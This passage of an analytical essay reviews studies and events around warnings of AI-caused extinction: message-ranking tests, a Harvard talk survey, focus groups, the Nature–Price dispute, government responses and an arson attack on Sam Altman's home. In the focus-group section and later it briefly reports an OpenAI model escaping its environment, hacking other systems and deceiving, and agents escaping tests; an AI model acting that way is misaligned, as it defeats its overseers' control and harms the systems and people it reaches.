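None of these experiments tested which warning would persuade people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out in a study for the Seismic Foundation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

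The test worked as follows.

1. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.
2. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random.
3. The participant chose the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
4. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

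Each participant therefore saw a typical message three or four times, each time against different messages. This method prevents people from calling every message very important, as they can when they rate each one separately.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

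This is good evidence that most Americans found these extinction messages less compelling than messages about jobs, but it does not show how many people would act on either. The ranking could be the same whether 30 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28 after reading about extinction, or only 3 and 0. A campaigner could use either message in the first case, but both would be nearly useless in the second.

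An average ranking can also hide a committed minority. If 97 people in 100 find extinction the least compelling subject and the other three are alarmed enough to quit their jobs and campaign, extinction will still rank last. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in the AI safety movement, including themselves, began with early warnings of mortal danger. They consider such people unusual, which is probably true, but a few unusual people may be enough to start a political movement.

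Their focus groups give another reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of how likely people are to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore lead to fewer petitions than its score suggests.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single message can also change a theme's result. One message about mental health, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so low that it lowered the whole theme's score. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not higher than the jobs theme.

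Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who wanted to know how to mobilise the public. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no motive to play down the danger. But they were arguing for a strategy of talking about everyday harms first, and they presented the test as support for it. They also wrote the messages, and a group that preferred to talk about extinction might have written different ones.

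The researchers attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to messages about AI. Their own results count against the explanation about death, because the theme of weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death, yet it did better than inequality and mental health. Lack of experience is a more plausible cause, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have never seen AI cause destruction on that scale.

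The same idea leads them to treat *The Day After* as a success, on the grounds that people in 1983 still remembered the Second World War. But the film did not transform Americans' views on nuclear weapons.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A short message gives people no time to follow an argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

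*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for 89 attendees who anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event, and whose two sets of answers could be matched. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

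The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose more than the average because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. It moved from the range of 40 to 60 per cent, reported as "50 per cent", to the range of 60 to 80, reported as "70 per cent".

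For example, five people might answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70 per cent, so the median, the middle answer, is 50. If one of the people who said 50 changes to 70, the median rises to 70, although the other four have not moved and the average has risen only from 54 to 58.

People who knew little about the subject changed most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
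|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The other eight did not change their views, which is more telling. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had a similar result. AI experts' concern rose slightly after they read texts on AI safety, but too little to rule out chance. Experts have probably heard the arguments before, so they have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little beforehand.

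The event had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour on another subject. The attendees had chosen to go to a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have raised their answers because they thought the researchers wanted higher numbers. Another 40 people answered only the first set of questions. If any of them left early because Soares had not convinced them, the published figures exaggerate the effect.

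Soares also co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to assess his own talk. But he and Kestin describe most of these limitations, and they report that he failed to persuade the experts.

### Belief, preference and persuasion

In studies by Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares, extinction headlines and a talk on extinction both raised people's estimates of the danger, but people ranked extinction last as a reason to act. These results are compatible because what people believe, which message they prefer, and whether an argument can persuade them are separate questions.

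In an invented example, a bookkeeper named Maria reads five headlines about extinction and rates AI's capability to cause a catastrophe as 3 out of 5, when she would otherwise have said 2. In a message test, she picks the warning about jobs as the most compelling, because her employer already uses AI for invoices, and the warning about extinction as the least. A friend then takes her to a lecture, where she follows the whole argument for the first time and raises her estimate of the risk from 30 to 50 per cent. Her responses are consistent with one another, and she has not signed a petition or written to anyone.

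The hour-long lecture at Harvard did not clearly change people's answers more than a few headlines did. The average change was about 6 points on a 100-point scale at Harvard, and about 6 or 7 per cent of the five-point scale in the headline experiments. The questions and audiences were too different for a proper comparison, and people at Harvard who began with high estimates had less room to raise them. Still, the published median of 70 per cent exaggerates how much more a lecture can do than headlines can.

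### Who gives the warning

Many extinction warnings come from people who build AI. Listeners might find these people more believable because they are admitting something bad about their own product, or might suspect them of advertising how powerful it is. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) gives a reason to expect distrust. In this survey, Americans rated AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But someone can think AI scientists are reckless and still believe them when they say their work is dangerous.

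The research firm Engagious tested responses to AI warnings in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

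For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

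The incident may well have been more persuasive than the executives, but the test cannot prove it, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may be why participants then mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The groups were small, and the firm was looking for a message that would build support for regulation.

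Engagious compared an appeal to authority with a story about something that had happened, so its results show more about the effect of evidence than about the effect of the speaker. A better test of the speaker's influence would give everyone the same warning and change only the name attached to it.

Participants in the July groups supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The proposals discussed in the research include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". If the wider public responds similarly, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could end the world before asking them to support such rules. An extinction warning might still affect how urgently people want the rules, or how much they would give up for them.

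The doubts people did express were mostly about whether regulation would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In terms of fear-appeal theory, these people doubted the remedy more than the threat. Researchers could test how much doubt about the remedy matters by giving everyone the same extinction warning, explaining in detail to only some of them how an agreement would be enforced, and comparing how many in each group write to their representatives.

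## Effects on scientific debate, policy and protest

Experiments can measure how a warning affects readers, but researchers cannot randomly assign extinction warnings to journals, governments or protest movements. They can only study individual cases, where it is usually easy to show that a warning came before a decision but much harder to show that the decision would have been different without it.

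### Nature's editorial and Price's reply

In June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risk" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. They compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

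In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused *Nature*'s editors of overlooking a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack could kill someone. Criminal courts would rather make the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Without claiming that AI will cause extinction, Price argues that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to meet it.

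Price offers the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could destroy the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. With three serious accidents a year, the rate is about one per 12 million flights, which he rounds to one in ten million.

The figure is for a single flight, and it is unclear what corresponds to a flight in AI. If it is the release of a new system, 1,000 releases at a risk of one in ten million each add up to a risk of about one in 10,000. An air crash is also a much smaller disaster than extinction. Extinction would kill 40 million times as many people as a crash that killed 200, and if the acceptable probability fell in proportion, it would be one in 400 trillion.

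Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe, so the principle seems to let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, a man who multiplies its value by its probability will hand over the wallet.

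Price finds this reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Surveys of AI researchers support him. Their median estimate of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome depends heavily on wording, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the real figure would be one in 20,000, which is still 500 times Price's limit.

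A sceptic can object that these estimates are only impressions. Price answers that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people who choose it rely on rough estimates too. His answer is a good reason to investigate the danger, which is all his principle requires. It is a much weaker reason to adopt any particular remedy, since remedies can also go badly wrong. The permanent world tyranny that Thiel fears would be a huge disaster too, so a low threshold for investigation covers both his warning and Yudkowsky's, and somebody still has to compare them.

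The editors also complained that talk of future risks draws attention away from present ones. Price asks why people should not care about both, since the same laws and institutions will have to deal with both, though he grants that time and money are limited. The headline experiments found no consistent distraction among readers, but they did not test effects on research budgets or parliamentary time.

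The dispute had been bitter since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on bias and other existing harms objected that the letter gave too much weight to speculation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the two sides are less distinct than they appear. Many people in both want stronger regulation, support some of the same proposals and distrust the companies. They differ mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control. If that is right, accusing the other side of fearmongering or callousness does not address their disagreement.

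### Whether companies spread the story to advertise AI

Three years after the *Nature* editorial, the science writer Philip Ball took up the charge against the companies in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, November 2026). The line under his headline calls AI-caused extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". In the article, he says more cautiously that the industry capitalised on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and that journalists have let these men decide who counts as an expert.

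Bristow and colleagues list several ways the companies benefit from these narratives. A company that calls its product a danger to humanity also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors and ambitious recruits. It can ask for complicated rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. It can also seem to welcome regulation while steering it away from copyright, privacy and pay. Media companies benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist quoted in Salon, thinks the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate change and employers who use AI as an excuse to dismiss workers.

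The charge is wrong about where the story came from. Turing, Wiener and Good described the danger decades before any of these companies existed. Yudkowsky turned against building superintelligence in about 2002. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Critics could still argue that companies later adopted the story because it suited them, which is closer to what Ball argues in the body of his article.

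Some people who gave warnings also acted against their own interests or their employers'. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that rising anxiety about AI then contributed to a fall in stock markets, an outcome companies would be unlikely to want from advertising.

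The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He took AI leaders' calls for regulation as a sign of a hoax, but the calls could equally be sincere.

The resignations are better evidence of sincerity than the chief executives' appeals for a slowdown. A slowdown that applies to everyone may suit a company that is already ahead, and the company risks little by asking for one if it expects governments to refuse. It would be fairer to judge a company by whether it supports rules that would restrict it more than its rivals, or delays a profitable product when nobody else does.

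Part of the case against the companies rests on the assumption that AI is not very capable. Salon's article calls language models "souped-up versions" of the predictive text on a phone and says there is no hard evidence that they will develop into anything godlike. The comparison to predictive text was already a poor one when the article appeared in September 2026. OpenAI had by then disclosed that several of its experimental models worked together in the Hugging Face attack. By the end of that autumn, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. This doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but critics can no longer explain the warnings as exaggerations about a trivial technology.

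A company that warns about the dangers of AI may be trying to sell its products. That is a reason to check its claims with people who earn nothing from AI, but it does not show that the claims are false.

### What each frame recommends

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three short manifestos to show how a description of the danger suggests a remedy. They are MIRI's essay *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

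| Text | Main danger | Remedy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A superintelligence destroys humanity | An international "off switch" that can halt development | Governments acting together, with technical experts |
| Andreessen | Regulation and pessimism hold back progress | Free markets and faster development | Entrepreneurs and engineers |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing injustice | Research that serves affected communities, and refusal to build harmful systems | People whom technology companies usually ignore |

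Someone who accepts one account of the danger will consider the remedies proposed for other dangers irrelevant. An agreement to halt superintelligence would not fix a biased hiring program that employers already use, and paying people in poor communities to help design research would not stop a company elsewhere from building a superintelligence.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for these ideas in government policy. Their clearest example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which treated the amount of computation used to train a system as a sign of how dangerous it might be. One threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A hiring program trained with 10²⁰ operations would be a million times below that threshold, even if it rejected thousands of qualified applicants because of their race. Such a threshold makes sense for guarding against systems of unprecedented ability but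 very little sense if the main danger is discrimination.

The claim that the order reduced governance to technical containment is overstated, because the order also had separate sections on workers and civil rights. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a mixed case. It studies whether advanced models might deceive people or escape control, which fits the extinction frame, but it also works on misuse, bias and societal resilience.

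It is harder to show that the frame produced the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or another route. They found a resemblance between texts and laws, and Ben Jones's warning about wet driveways applies here too. Officials may have chosen a computing threshold because they feared a superintelligence, or because computation is one of the few things about an AI system that anyone can measure before its release. Interviews with the people who drafted the order would help settle this.

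Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to monitor what AI systems actually do, record the harm and adjust the rules. They point out that nuclear regulators improved their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but concede that people who fear extinction expect no second chance after a loss of control. Their proposal also depends on a view of the danger, because governments can learn from accidents only if small ones come first, and they leave open whether that will happen.

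### Bletchley, Washington and Beijing

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covered bias and privacy but did not mention extinction.

The summit came seven months after the open letter asking for a pause and five months after the statement on extinction. It also came a year after the release of ChatGPT, which might have been enough to bring governments together. There is more direct evidence that the warnings reached the European Union. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament. But the 2023 warnings cannot explain the basic design of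 the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are, because the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021.

The open letter shows how little a prominent warning can achieve. No leading company announced the six-month pause it asked for.

In the United States, Trump openly ridiculed warnings about AI in a series of posts on his social network on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I am the Hoax Buster", and describing the supposed hoax as the idea that AI will "take over, consume, and destroy the World". In another post, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he said the people behind it had earlier predicted that climate change would end the world, and that they were working for others who did not have American interests at heart.

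A week later Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI". Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) gives the full post, in which he also promised to be careful and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". This remedy follows from his view of the danger. If AI can cause only ordinary kinds of harm, prosecutors can punish companies afterward, but that would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

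The warnings of 2026 probably did not cause Trump's opposition to regulation. In January 2025 he had already signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, and he had announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to support AI development. The New Republic reports that he has also bought millions of dollars of shares in technology companies. The warnings may have changed how he defended his policy. He now had a specific prediction to mock, and he could group AI with climate change and other subjects on which his supporters already distrusted experts.

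That could eventually divide the public by party, as happened with climate change. Politico's poll found that left-wing and right-wing voters were about equally likely to think it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, but interviewing began the day before Trump's posts. Another poll with the same wording would show whether the two groups have since moved apart, but it could not by itself show that Trump was the reason.

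The New Republic also mentions that Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings that September. But in November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

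The term "intelligence explosion" goes back to Good, so the essay draws on the same tradition as the American warnings. It is much less clear why the journal used the term when it did. The American debate could have prompted the essay, but so could the reports of AI agents escaping from tests, or concerns that Chinese scientists had held for years. The essay also does not have the force of law. Oldenburg and Papyshev found in 2025 that Chinese policy treated AI mainly as a tool for economic modernisation and social stability. A fear of losing control of AI could fit that policy quite easily, since a government that values stability has its own reasons to keep AI under control.

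### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a fire damaged a driveway gate at one of Sam Altman's houses in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters.

The remaining details are allegations, set out most fully in an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). According to the affidavit, the man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at 3:37 a.m., reached the headquarters at about 5 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers reportedly found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document on him. One part of the document was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and another named AI executives and investors and gave addresses for them. The document also said that if he was going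 to advocate killing, he "must lead by example".

The man has pleaded not guilty to state charges including attempted murder, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender said he had advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and acted because of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". At a hearing on 8 July, she described his condition at the time as acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He also faces federal charges.

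Some news reports made it sound more settled than it was that the attack was terrorism. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* said federal authorities were labelling it domestic terrorism. The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), said prosecutors would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

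He had spent time on forums about AI risk. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, says he had no role in the group but joined its open forum about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages there. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Another group, Stop AI, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting.

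### Whether apocalyptic warnings lead to violence

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that apocalyptic talk about AI contributes to the danger of violence because people who believe the end is near will take greater risks and accept more extreme measures. Abrams points to the attack on Altman's home, Theodore Kaczynski's bombs and the Zizians, a cult-like group that broke away from the online community around LessWrong and has been linked to six deaths. Abrams also compares AI warnings with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and of white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society.

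Matthew Billet's survey gives some evidence for the first step, the link between expecting the end of the world and accepting extreme measures. But supporting martial law in a questionnaire is very different from throwing a firebomb.

The examples are weaker evidence because Abrams chose cases that ended in violence, so they cannot show how often people who hear apocalyptic warnings become violent. The comparison with the Islamic State and the white supremacists is also weak. Their leaders call for violence and welcome the collapse of the present order, whereas people who warn that AI will cause extinction want to prevent it, and most of their organisations reject violence. The dead in the Zizian case include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, who had nothing to do with AI.

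Abrams also writes about the attack on Altman's home as if a court had already established who did it and why. If the prosecutors are right about the document, the man believed that AI threatened humanity and gave this as his reason. A stated reason is important evidence, but it does not rule out psychosis, which can build on fears a person already has, or show how the forums affected him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, notes that nobody knows how much other people's rhetoric influenced him and how much he sought out the forum because he was already afraid.

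Violence over AI also happens without any mention of extinction. Three days before the San Francisco attack, after a data centre was approved in an Indianapolis councilman's district, someone reportedly fired shots into his home and left a note reading "no data centers". *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) describes people online who praised the San Francisco attack by comparing it with the killing of a health insurance executive. Mowshowitz writes that threats against politicians of both American parties have risen in recent years, which cannot be attributed to AI.

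Such violence is rare. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of American adults, or about 45 million people, thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But this does not prove that warnings are harmless. If one in ten million of these people turned violent in a given year, and more frightening language doubled that rate, the number of attackers would rise from about four or five to about nine. A survey could not detect the change, but the additional attackers could still kill people.

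OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to view criticism of AI. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said some of it was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they should not voice their concerns. He later read Lehane's full remarks and thought them more reasonable. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

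Following that advice requires knowing which words are dangerous. Abrams wants company leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", and counts Altman's remark to senators that AI "can go quite wrong" as apocalyptic. If a remark that mild is too much, hardly any honest warning would be acceptable. Mowshowitz proposes a more workable rule. He still tells readers that AI will probably kill everyone, but he asks them not to call AI developers murderers or evil, or to say that the companies brought violence on themselves. This rule limits what people say about their opponents but leaves them free to describe the danger. Nobody has tested whether it would prevent attacks.

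The same warnings have also led to peaceful organisations. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack, and Stop AI says it removed its co-founders after they made provocative statements about violence. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, says it exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act on their concerns. If such groups stopped talking about extinction, some frightened people might calm down, but others might conclude that they had no lawful way left to be heard. One suspect's case is not enough to determine which effect would be larger. If the suspect carried out the attack, PauseAI's forum did not prevent it. Nobody can count the people whom such groups have talked out of violence.

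Mowshowitz argues that violence is immoral and that nothing damages the cause more. The sociologist Doug McAdam, whom Duffy interviewed, is less sure about the damage. He says a violent fringe can make a movement's moderates seem more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned the attack. Campaigners therefore cannot safely argue against violence by claiming that it never works.

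Keeping quiet about a real danger can also kill people. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. NASA officials were appalled by the advice to delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. Price recalls that NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

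Boisjoly's language was as alarming as much of what people now say about AI, and it was accurate. He also named the part that would fail and the conditions that would cause it to fail, and he recommended waiting for warmer weather. Few warnings about AI are that specific, partly because nobody has yet built the machine they describe.
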